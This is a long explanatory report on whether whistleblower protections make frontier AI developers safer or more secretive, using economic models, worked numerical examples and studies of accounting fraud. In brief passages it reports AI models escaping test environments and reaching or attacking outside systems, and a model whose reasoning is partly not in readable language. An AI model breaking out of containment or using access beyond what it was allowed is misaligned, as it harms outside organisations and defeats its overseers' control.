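# Do whistleblower protections make AI companies safer or more secretive?

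## Two predictions about companies whose staff can report them

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. Many countries forbid employers to punish whistleblowers. American legislators have recently written or proposed similar rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People usually judge these laws by what happens after a report, such as whether the employee kept the job or a regulator acted. But managers who know that their staff can safely report them may also plan differently from the start, even if nobody ever reports anything.

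One prediction is that when staff can report a company, its managers will drop unsafe projects and fix problems sooner. The opposing prediction is that they will carry on as before and make sure fewer people know.

### What a protection law contains

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct, illegal activity or other wrongdoing in an organisation. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm to someone for reporting. Any such law has to specify whom it protects, what they can report, who can receive the report, and what remedy they have if the employer retaliates anyway.

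One example of whistleblower protection is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) goes through it provision by provision. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It leaves out researchers at outside evaluation organisations because they work for somebody else, although they often test a model before release and may be the first to see that a developer has reported its results selectively. It protects reports of either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security to which the company has failed to respond appropriately. Employees are protected if they reasonably believe what they report, even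 if they turn out to be wrong.

A report is protected if it goes to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress, but not if it goes to a newspaper. An employee who suffers retaliation can win back the job, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, and has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation. Employees cannot waive these rights by signing a confidentiality agreement.

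Existing American law is patchier. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, though separate ones cover railway workers, food workers and some others. The most important law for AI staff has been a section of California's labour code, because most frontier developers are headquartered there. It protects employees who report a breach of any law, either to the government or within the company.

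Whistleblower protections reduce the risks of speaking up, while rewards add an incentive to do so. The American securities regulator, the SEC, has run a programme since 2011 that offers both. It pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalty their tip leads to, so they receive nothing if there is no penalty. In the 2024 fiscal year, 47 people received rewards, against roughly 24,980 tips, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026).

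Where a report goes also matters a lot to a company. An internal channel (a hotline, an office, a set procedure) lets managers fix the problem, or bury it, before anyone else hears. With external disclosure to a regulator, legislator or journalist, managers lose the chance to act first.

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of them (the sources left some cases unclear). Harassment was the most common form of retaliation and unjust dismissal the second most common. Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and half externally, but by the last report at least 83 per cent had reported externally.

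These are famous cases in which the tip got through. A concern that a manager resolved within a week does not end up on a Wikipedia list, and neither, usually, does an employee who spoke up, faced no reprisal and went back to work. The rate of retaliation is therefore probably higher here than among whistleblowers in general. The shift towards external reporting may be better supported, since Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that also found it and was not skewed towards famous cases.

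### Deterrence and defensive secrecy

The deterrence prediction is that protecting whistleblowers leads managers to drop dangerous plans or make them safe. If a law penalizes companies for punishing employees who report, more of the people who know about a danger will be willing to report it. Managers expect this and see exposure as more likely, so a plan that once looked worth the risk no longer does. Beri and Baker apply the same reasoning to international agreements on AI, where a country has less reason to cheat if an insider is likely to reveal it, provided the penalty outweighs what the country stands to gain.

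In a milder version, managers improve their internal channels so that they hear of trouble before a regulator does. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for such protection, argues in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that when countries pass protection laws, companies often improve their internal reporting and senior leaders learn of problems earlier. Koch is an advocate and the article gives no figures, but the mechanism is reasonable. The journalist who wrote the article has worked with many whistleblowers and writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the media or legislators, so most of their employers had a chance to listen.

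The defensive secrecy prediction also starts with managers who worry that the law makes staff more likely to report them. Any employee who knows about the plan could now become a witness, and any memo about it could become evidence. If managers tell fewer employees or write fewer memos, exposure becomes less likely or less damaging, but the conduct continues.

A made-up example shows how little separates the two outcomes. Suppose a shortcut in testing saves a company $10 million, but exposure would cost it $100 million. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $5 million, and a manager who looks only at the money takes the shortcut. If a protection law raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to $20 million, which is more than the shortcut saves. But suppose the manager can bring the chance back to 5 per cent by telling fewer people, which makes the work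 slower and clumsier and costs $2 million. The shortcut and the secrecy together then have an expected cost of $7 million, which is less than the $10 million saved, so the manager goes ahead with both.

In that last case the public may be worse off than with no law at all, because fewer people can notice a fault. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. If a company built AGI in secret, the essay argues, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

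Defensive secrecy takes three forms. Managers can inform fewer people, often through compartmentalisation, in which each employee gets only the information their task requires. They can keep fewer records. They can also make decisions in calls or meetings without minutes, so that the people present know what was decided but cannot prove it.

Beri and Baker's cases hint at why compartmentalisation might work. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and hardly any had seen only a fragment of it, as we would expect if people who see only a fragment seldom report it. But the sample contains only people who reported with some success, so it cannot show how many others saw a fragment and kept quiet.

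Managers who fear exposure can also punish staff or pay them to stay silent. Unlike secrecy, neither keeps information from the employee. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, they said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, and the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whichever account is right, a dismissal can discourage the people who remain from speaking. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings and the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The best-known case of payment is also from OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo,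 a researcher who left in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Protection laws target these two responses. They forbid punishing employees who report, and the better ones also void contracts that buy silence. But they do not give employees a right to information. A manager who can no longer threaten or pay people to keep quiet can still keep them uninformed, so a law that works well against retaliation could make a company more secretive.

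### A design that twenty people know

A frontier developer might limit knowledge of a new model's design to twenty people. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to have the design, so showing it to two thousand employees would be careless. But the limit also reduces the number of people who could tell a regulator that the design makes the model harder to supervise. Managers may want to guard against spies, witnesses, or both, and the access list looks the same in each case.

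The example is realistic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI let only cleared staff discuss its o1 model during its development, and describes the company's wider restrictions as a guard against copying by rivals. Design choices can also directly affect safety. In September 2026, a press report revealed that part of the reasoning in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would not be in readable language (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible and would share more about the architecture later.

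The same person can have both kinds of motive. AI Futures Project expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear competitors who would race harder, a public backlash, and being shut down. Only the fear of competitors is about security in the ordinary sense. Outsiders can't observe a manager's motives directly, so they have to infer them from circumstances.

Timing is the easiest of these to check. A restriction that follows a theft or a rival's attempt at copying looks like a security measure. If it comes soon after a new whistleblower law, or after an employee has gone to a regulator about safety, the company is more likely to be limiting what staff could report. Timing can be ambiguous, though, because all of these events can happen at a large AI company in a single year.

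It also helps to know which subjects the company has restricted. Training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are well worth stealing. The minutes of an argument over whether to delay a release would interest a regulator far more than a competitor. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities falls in between. LawAI warns that disclosing it publicly could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce those capabilities, so a company has a legitimate reason to restrict access to an alarming bioweapons result.

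The best evidence is probably whether safety staff and the board keep their access. A company that worries about spies can put a few safety researchers and directors among the twenty, after the same background checks as everyone else. If it leaves them out, fear of theft is a poor explanation for the secrecy, because these are the people whose job is to object. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had real spies to fear, and the Soviet Union found out about it even though Congress did not. Its leaders had worked hard to hide it from Congress, in part, as AI Futures Project notes, because they feared that Congress would cut off the money.

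### Why AI developers are a special case

Much of what could make an AI company dangerous is legal. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American requirement to disclose alarming model behaviour discovered in testing, unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a sector-specific rule. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little coaxing, provides extremely effective help in making bioweapons. If the release breaks no law, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who warns the government. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a release may be lawful even if it violates the company's own published safety policy. SB 53, a California AI statute from the same year, has since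 covered some of these reports, where the risk is above a catastrophic threshold.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee.

The threat of exposure deters companies less when the dangerous conduct is lawful. A company caught committing fraud pays a fine. One exposed for doing something dangerous but lawful may lose customers, goodwill and political support, which managers do fear, but it may face no penalty. A reward scheme modeled on the SEC's, which gives whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, would then pay nothing. Companies also have less reason to be secretive when exposure does less harm, though they may still hide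 a lawful practice so that nobody makes it unlawful.

AI companies are also unusual because the evidence about an unreleased model is in internal test results, chat messages and code. Outsiders can't check it the way they can sample the river below a chemical plant. In a 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before it was announced. During that time insiders are almost the only possible source, and they take a legal risk if they hand over documents. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but, as LawAI explains, only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. It does not cover disclosing a frightening test result from a company that has broken no law.

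Evidence of this sort is also easy to restrict. A former OpenAI engineer described a company that divided its information among separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo. Managers can stop a hundred employees from seeing evidence in such a system by changing a setting. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the company's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The employees had sent their warnings by e-mail. If they had only spoken to the executives, an investigator would have had little evidence beyond their word.

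## Models of when a manager keeps staff uninformed

The earlier example of a shortcut in testing treated the chance of exposure as a single number. That chance depends on how many people know about the shortcut and how likely each is to report it, and a manager can weigh these two factors separately.

The numbers are again invented. As before, the shortcut gains the company $10 million and exposure would cost it $100 million. If n people know about the shortcut and each independently reports it with probability q, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Normally 20 people would know. The manager can cut the number to five, but this costs $4 million in lost efficiency because colleagues who might have helped no longer can. A stronger protection law raises q.

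| Chance that each person reports | Exposure if 20 know | Net gain if 20 know | Exposure if 5 know | Net gain if 5 know | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 6.1 | 1.0% | 5.0 | Take the shortcut openly |
| 1% | 18.2% | −8.2 | 4.9% | 1.1 | Take it secretly |
| 2% | 33.2% | −23.2 | 9.6% | −3.6 | Abandon it |

As protection improves, the company first becomes secretive and only later gives up the shortcut. With these numbers, it switches to secrecy when q passes about 0.28 per cent and abandons the shortcut at about 1.2 per cent. Between about 0.28 and 0.53 per cent, the company would have taken the shortcut even if it could not limit who knew, so the law's only effect is to make the company hide it. From there up to about 1.2 per cent, the company takes the shortcut only because the manager can reduce the number of people who know about it.

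Legislators could strengthen protection further, until the company could not trust even five people with the secret. They could also make secrecy more expensive. If it cost more than 7.4 instead of 4, it would never be the best choice, and the company would go straight from taking the shortcut openly to dropping it. A third option is to punish concealment more heavily. If being caught hiding the shortcut cost 150 instead of 100, the secret version would lose 1.35 at a reporting probability of 1 per cent, and the company would abandon it.

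The example assumes that q stays the same when the group shrinks, which is doubtful. A manager who picks five people will pick loyal ones, which makes secrecy safer than it appears in the table. Secrecy could also be riskier than it appears there, because each person in a group of 20 may assume that somebody else will report, and colleagues who are shut out of a smaller group may get suspicious. Nobody has measured q for a real AI company, so the example can show that secrecy may come before deterrence, but not how far any particular company has moved from one to the other.

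### A defect that the worker could fix

Lin Nan of Purdue University and Ronghuo Zheng of the University of Texas at Austin modelled a manager who is not planning any wrongdoing but has found a defect, such as a safety flaw, and must decide whether to tell a worker about it. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, outlines the model. A worker who knows about the defect can either fix it or report it outside the company. A repair benefits everyone, while a report lowers the share price, which the manager cares about.

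When the reward for whistleblowers is moderate, a worker who learns of a defect usually fixes it and only sometimes reports it. The manager tells the worker because the benefit of a likely repair outweighs the risk of a report. As the reward grows, reporting becomes more attractive than fixing, and at some point the manager expects the risk to outweigh the benefit. The manager then tells nobody, so the bigger reward leads to fewer reports and leaves the defect unfixed.

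Another invented example, far simpler than the model itself, shows the turning point. Suppose the manager gains 30 from a repair and loses 50 from a report. If the worker reports with probability p and otherwise makes the repair, the manager's expected gain from telling the worker is 30(1 − p) − 50p, or 30 − 80p. That is 14 when p is 20 per cent and −10 when p is 50 per cent. A reward that raises p from 20 to 50 per cent therefore leads the manager to stop telling the worker, which ends both the reports and the repairs.

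This is the reverse of the shortcut example, where moderate pressure produced secrecy and strong pressure produced deterrence, because the company could always drop the shortcut. A manager can't drop a defect that already exists, so more pressure leads to silence, never to deterrence. The shortcut example suggests making protection as strong as possible when the danger is a plan that managers can still abandon, while Nan and Zheng's model suggests stopping at a moderate level when it is a flaw that they have discovered and would like to repair. Zheng concludes that regulators should set rewards case by case.

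The model is about rewards, and a large payment gives workers a reason to report a defect they could have fixed in an afternoon. Protection from retaliation removes a reason to keep quiet, but a worker who only wants the defect gone will still find it easier to fix it than to report it. A law that protects staff without paying them is therefore less likely to produce the model's result.

Zheng cites the blood-testing company Theranos as a real case in which limited information made harm worse. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, restricted information about its faulty devices so tightly that employees struggled to see how large the problem was. Theranos does show the damage secrecy can do, but it fits the model poorly. Holmes, who went to jail over the affair, looks more like the manager with the shortcut, and there is no sign that she would have shared the information and had the devices repaired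 if rewards for whistleblowers had been smaller.

The model also assumes that the manager learns of the defect first. This fits a recall decision at a car company better than it fits AI research, where the people running the tests often know about a problem before any executive does, so a manager can't withhold it from them. At OpenAI, for instance, employees warned executives about security. *Whistleblowing*, a 2008 article in the *American Political Science Review*, has a model closer to this situation. An employee's effort determines how good a project is, a manager decides whether to approve it and whether to discipline the employee, and the employee can bypass the manager and go to a politician. Protection helps the politician learn the truth, but it can also make it harder for the manager to motivate the employee to work hard, a drawback that is unrelated to keeping anyone uninformed.

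Managers control how hard the company looks for problems. *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, by Nan, Qiu and Zheng, models a manager who chooses in advance how accurate the company's early-warning system will be. Without whistleblowers, a manager who wants to maximise the firm's value chooses a perfectly accurate system. When an employee might report what the system shows, the manager may prefer a less accurate one. If the whistleblower's reward is large enough, the best system is biased towards favourable readings when defects are likely and towards unfavourable readings when they are unlikely.

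The problem in this paper is reports without merit, not a manager hiding misconduct. Such reports can get a sound project closed and give the employee less reason to work at finding and fixing defects. Reports with substance raise both the firm's value and the employee's effort. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides how thoroughly to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A weak test may produce no alarming result for anyone to report, so nobody has to restrict access to anything.

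### Leaks and exaggeration

A manager can also keep talking to staff without telling them the whole truth. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who controls one dollar of the company's cash. The manager invests a share x in a project and diverts the rest for private benefit. The project produces a cash flow, ω, which is x on average. Only the manager sees ω exactly, while the public gets a rough figure, such as an earnings announcement.

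The manager also sends the employee a private message, t, about how the project is going. The employee uses it to choose an action, and the company loses value when the action is a poor fit for the project's true state. The employee can leak a blurred version of the message to investors, and gets a larger reward for a clearer leak. The manager's pay depends on the share price, so the manager wants investors to believe the project is doing well.

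Investors set the price by giving some weight to the public figure and some weight, b, to the leak. The manager's best message to the employee is then t = ω + (b/τ)ε, where τ measures how much the manager loses by exaggerating and ε is a personal quirk of the manager's that nobody else can observe. The more weight investors give to leaks, the more the manager exaggerates to the employee, because the employee's leak will pass the exaggeration on to investors. The employee can't subtract the exaggeration without knowing ε, so the message becomes less informative and the employee makes worse decisions.

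Larger rewards therefore have two opposing effects. They make investors better informed, so the manager gains more from real results and diverts less cash, but they also make the employee worse informed. Banerjee and colleagues prove that misconduct always falls as the reward rises. The company's value also rises if it matters little how well the employee's action fits the facts. If this matters a lot, the value first rises and then falls.

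Solving the paper's equations for one case gives a sense of the size of these effects. The parameters are set to 1, as in the paper's illustrations, except that a poor fit is twice as costly. Without a reward, the manager invests 50 cents of the dollar and the company is worth 0.50. At a reward of 0.5, the manager invests 56 cents and the value rises to 0.53. At a reward of 3, the manager invests 77 cents, but the value falls to 0.40. The manager is stealing less than half as much as with no reward, yet the company is worth less because the employee is acting on bad information.

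How bad this is depends on what the employee does. The model measures the value of the firm, and someone who cares only about misconduct could read it as a case for large rewards. But if the employee's job is to keep an AI model from doing harm, a decision based on an inflated message is itself dangerous. Unlike the result about defects, this one also applies to protection. The employee's effort to leak depends on the reward divided by the cost of leaking, so a law that halves the cost, such as by preventing dismissal, has the same effect as one that doubles the reward.

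Better public disclosure gives the manager less reason to mislead the employee, because investors who can rely on the official figures pay less attention to leaks. Investment and the company's value both rise. Banerjee and colleagues find that this still holds when the manager can also distort the public figures, provided outsiders scrutinise those figures more closely. In that version, large rewards can still reduce the company's value, though they also lead the manager to distort the public figures less.

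There is little evidence yet on the model's central prediction, that stronger incentives to report make internal communication worse. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, in which companies accused by their employees were more likely to have unclear internal channels. But unclear channels may be why those employees went outside the company.

### Older arguments about crime, liability and leaks

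Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, asked how a criminal organisation should distribute information among its members. Sharing it widely makes the organisation more efficient, in particular because it helps members trust each other, which matters when they can't go to court over a broken promise. But it also leaves the organisation more exposed to the police. Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that this trade-off can explain both hierarchies and cells, which are small groups kept apart from each other. The best structure also depends on the authorities' detection strategy.

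The shortcut example left out this kind of compartmentalisation. Suppose the manager divides the 20 people into four cells of five, each with a quarter of the plan, and a report from one cell does a quarter of the damage, or 25. If each person reports with probability 1 per cent, each cell has a 4.9 per cent chance of exposure, and the expected loss is 4 × 4.9% × 25 = 4.9. That equals the loss when only five people know everything, but all 20 can keep working. If a quarter of the plan looks harmless on its own, the loss is even smaller.

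The comparison with crime has limits. Gang members are usually all guilty and have reason to fear the police themselves, while most employees have done nothing wrong and lose little if the truth comes out. Companies can also rely on contracts, so they need less of the shared information that holds a gang together. When they compartmentalise, they mainly lose the benefit of colleagues checking each other's work.

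Managers may also prefer not to find out what their own staff are doing. Arlen (1994) gave an economic explanation in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. It applies to companies that are liable for any wrong their employees commit, whatever the company did to prevent it. If such a company monitors its staff, for example by recording brokers' phone calls, it deters some wrongs but makes the authorities more likely to discover the others.

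*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring employees increases the fines a company expects to pay. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong and the authorities detect each with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees do it, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, since it makes monitoring more expensive in the same proportion. Companies face this risk in practice. In the case of the securities firm Princeton Newport, the government used the firm's own trading records and tapes of its traders' calls.

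The argument assumes that the company maximises its profits, that employees commit the wrongs without the company's encouragement, and that the authorities have some chance of obtaining what the monitoring finds, through a subpoena or from an insider. Arlen and Kraakman mention cash rewards for informants as one way such information gets out, so a whistleblower law could give companies another reason not to monitor.

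Such a law could also do the reverse. Suppose it leads colleagues to report more of what they see, raising the chance of detection without monitoring from one in five to two in five. Suppose too that five employees still commit the wrong and that the chance of detection with monitoring stays at one in two. The company now expects to pay two fines if it doesn't monitor and one and a half if it does, so monitoring saves money if it costs less than half a fine.

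How much Arlen's argument matters therefore depends largely on whether staff would know about the problem without monitoring. If engineers have skipped a required safety test, their colleagues probably know, and managers gain little by not monitoring. The argument should worry AI regulators most when there is a dangerous capability that nobody has tested for, because no employee knows about it until the company runs the test.

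Arlen and Kraakman propose keeping penalties high but reducing them for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. Courts then have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough, which is harder for human effort than for equipment such as a tape recorder. Hamdani and Klement warn that penalties harsh enough to put a professional firm, such as an accounting firm, out of business might discourage it from monitoring.

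Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought leaking was useful mainly because secretive organisations harm themselves by guarding against it. In a post of 31 December 2006, reproduced in History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto*, he argued that the more secretive or unjust an organisation is, the more its leaders fear leaks. They respond by cutting back on efficient internal communication. He called the resulting loss a "secrecy tax" and expected it to leave the organisation less able to adapt and hold on to power. Open and just organisations would lose little this way, so they would gain on the others.

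In the shortcut example, this tax is the 4 that the company gives up when it cuts the list to five. If the tax rises above 7.4, secrecy stops being worthwhile, and to that extent Assange's argument works. But he also has to assume that unjust organisations have more to hide than just ones, and that they have rivals strong enough to take advantage of their weakness. An AI company that guards its designs against theft incurs the tax even if its conduct is blameless, and a market leader may be able to bear it for years. Assange also wanted unjust organisations to become less competent. That could backfire with an AI developer, because a company whose staff can't talk to each other may build the same system and understand it less well.

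In a model by Friebel and Guriev, paying for silence also rewards poor performance. Top managers overstate the company's earnings, and when a division manager finds evidence of this and threatens to reveal it, they pay the division manager to keep quiet. Division managers are more likely to have such evidence when their own division is doing badly, so managers of weak divisions are more likely to be paid.

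### Why fewer reports can be good or bad news

In all these models, it is hard to judge a protection law by counting reports, because the count depends on how much wrongdoing there is, how many people see it, and how willing they are to report it. If reports fall by half after a new law, managers may have reduced wrongdoing, frightened staff out of reporting it, or let fewer people know about it. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel have studied the case in which a wrongdoer can threaten the witness. In that case, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

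A rise in claims is no easier to interpret. Claims of sexual harassment increased sharply in 2017 as the #MeToo movement grew. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, published by NAVEX, a company that runs employee hotlines, asks whether harassment had increased or people had become more willing to speak up about problems that had gone on for years, a question that can't be answered from the number of claims alone.

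Regulators can make matters worse if they misread silence from potential whistleblowers. In *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* (2025), Nan, Tang and Ye model an auditor who checks a company's accounts and an enforcer who may investigate afterwards. In their model, when whistleblowing becomes more common, the enforcer investigates more after a tip but less without one, because the enforcer takes silence as a sign that the accounts are sound. The auditor may then take less care as well. In *Online Supplemental Materials to Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing*, Nan, Tang and Ye extend the model to companies that choose how hard to work at misreporting, and find that more whistleblowing leads to more misreporting under some conditions.

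In that model, silence has innocent causes, such as an insider who got the wrong impression or decided not to speak, but a manager who restricts information can produce silence on purpose. Suppose half of all companies have a dangerous defect, and each person who knows about it independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If 20 people would know about a defect, a company with no reports has an 11 per cent chance of having one. If only five would know, the chance is 37 per cent. A regulator who assumes the number is 20 when it is five will therefore greatly underestimate the risk at a company with no reports.

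To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. Random audits can estimate how much wrongdoing there is. Anonymous surveys can estimate how many employees saw any and how many of those reported it. Each explanation should produce a different pattern in these results.

| Why reports fell | Wrongdoing found by random audits | Staff who saw wrongdoing | Share of those who reported it |
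|---|---|---|---|
| Less wrongdoing | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| More fear | Steady or rises | Steady or rises | Falls |
| Fewer witnesses | Steady or rises | Falls | Steady |

Retaliation complaints and reports from former employees, who have less to lose, help to detect fear among staff. Access lists, meeting invitations and chat channel membership show whether fewer people had access to the information. Studies of fraud and of who holds information inside listed companies have used some data of this kind.

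Audits work less well if managers have also stopped writing things down. An auditor who finds no memo about a skipped test may conclude that nobody skipped it, so the evidence looks the same whether there was less wrongdoing or just fewer witnesses. Researchers then have to look at results that managers can't edit, such as accidents or how the finished product behaves when outsiders test it.

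## What American whistleblower laws did to accounting fraud

Researchers have tested the deterrence prediction most thoroughly on accounting fraud. American whistleblower laws began to apply to different companies at different times, and listed companies publish standardized accounts every year, so researchers can compare a company's accounts before and after a law applied to it.

The oldest of these laws is the federal False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers had sold defective weapons to the Union Army. Under amendments from 1986, private citizens can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The company pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty. By 2015 such suits had brought in more than $33 billion, according to Lee (2017), in *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?*

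The federal act doesn't help when a company deceives only its shareholders. But states began passing their own versions in 1987, and states own shares through their employees' pension funds. A company that falsifies its accounts may therefore be defrauding a state. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had acts broad enough to cover this. Another 11 states had acts covering only fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

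Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The act bars listed companies from punishing employees who report financial fraud and requires them to give employees a confidential way to complain to the board's audit committee, but it offers whistleblowers no reward. Employees who suffer retaliation can file a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, but in the law's first years they rarely won.

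Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme offers rewards as well as protection, though rewards are available only when the penalties exceed $1 million. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they go through a lawyer, and the SEC pays more to those who reported internally first. The programme has paid out more than $2.2 billion, according to the National Law Review. According to Better Markets (2023), an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, the largest award up to 2023 was almost $279 million, reportedly for a tip about bribery at the telecommunications company Ericsson.

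### After an employee complains

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) studied 317 listed companies that employees had named in retaliation complaints to OSHA between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Compared with control firms, these companies misreported less after the complaint and avoided tax less aggressively. The improvement lasted for at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

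Companies respond differently to a complaint than to a law. OSHA has to pass these complaints on to the SEC, as Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, so a company named in one has good reason to expect an investigation. Its managers may become careful for a few years even if the law had never worried them. Sarbanes-Oxley was already in force when these employees complained, and Wilde found that their companies had been significantly more likely than others to misreport before the complaints. Some of the improvement may also have happened without any complaint, because a company that has inflated its revenue one year finds it harder to do so again the next.

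The sample also leaves out employees who reported a problem and suffered no retaliation. Wilde's result is good evidence that complaints are often well founded and that companies change after them. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of companies where nobody complained, which are the ones that matter for the deterrence prediction.

### Estimating fraud that nobody has caught

The number of frauds that regulators detect is as hard to interpret as the number of reports. The share of companies caught committing fraud is the share that commit it multiplied by their chance of being caught. A whistleblower law should reduce fraud and increase the chance of catching it, so the share caught could rise or fall. If fraud falls from 10 to 8 per cent of companies while the chance of being caught rises from 30 to 40 per cent, the share caught rises from 3 to 3.2 per cent, even though the law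 has reduced fraud.

Most of the studies therefore use a score calculated from published accounts. The best known is the F-score, which Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. They examined how the accounts of companies that the SEC had penalised for misstatements differed from those of other companies. A company that invents a sale, for instance, receives no cash for it, so it records the money as owed by a customer. Unusual growth in these receivables is a warning sign.

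The formula gives each warning sign a weight and adds them up:

v = constant + 0.79 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × change in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × new shares or debt

Accruals are, roughly, income and costs that the company has booked before cash changes hands. Soft assets are the share of assets that are neither cash nor property, plant and equipment, which makes them easier to overvalue. The formula e^v/(1 + e^v) turns the total, v, into a probability. The F-score is that probability divided by 0.37 per cent, the average probability in the data, so a company with a score of 1 is average. If its receivables grow by an extra 10 per cent of its total assets, that term alone raises the score to about 1.29.

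Companies that misstated their accounts had an average score of 1.9 in the years they did so. That score corresponds to only a 0.7 per cent probability of misstatement, so a high score is weak evidence against any single company. The score is more useful when averaged over thousands of companies, because a change that affects one group and not another is then hard to attribute to chance.

### After a new law

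Lee used the fact that state pension funds buy and sell shares. If a fund from a state with a broad False Claims Act owned part of a company, the company's employees could claim a reward for reporting accounting fraud, wherever it was based. Lee followed 3,164 companies from 2001 to 2010, of which 1,532 came under such an act. About 80 per cent of these did so when a fund bought their shares, and the rest when a state that already owned shares passed an act.

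Exposure lowered companies' F-scores by 7 per cent relative to companies whose exposure did not change, a fall of about 0.026 percentage points from the average probability of 0.37 per cent. The effect took two to three years to appear and then lasted. It was slightly larger, at 9 per cent, when Lee counted only companies that became exposed because a state passed an act, so the funds' choice of shares probably doesn't explain the effect. Leaving out companies once their home state had passed an act made little difference.

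Lee also ran a placebo test with the acts that cover only Medicaid fraud. These shouldn't affect the accounts of companies outside health care, and Lee found no statistically significant effect. But the estimate was about half as large as the main one and came from only 372 companies. The test offers limited reassurance because its result is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

A bigger doubt is whether managers knew about the threat. They would have had to realise that an out-of-state pension fund owned their shares and that its state's law therefore applied to them. Lee relies on a 2007 law review article for this reading of the acts, but 36 per cent of the exposed companies had become exposed three years earlier, in 2004. If awareness mattered, companies in which the funds held larger stakes should have responded more, and they did not. Lee takes this to mean that exposure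 itself matters, but it could also mean that something else about these companies was changing.

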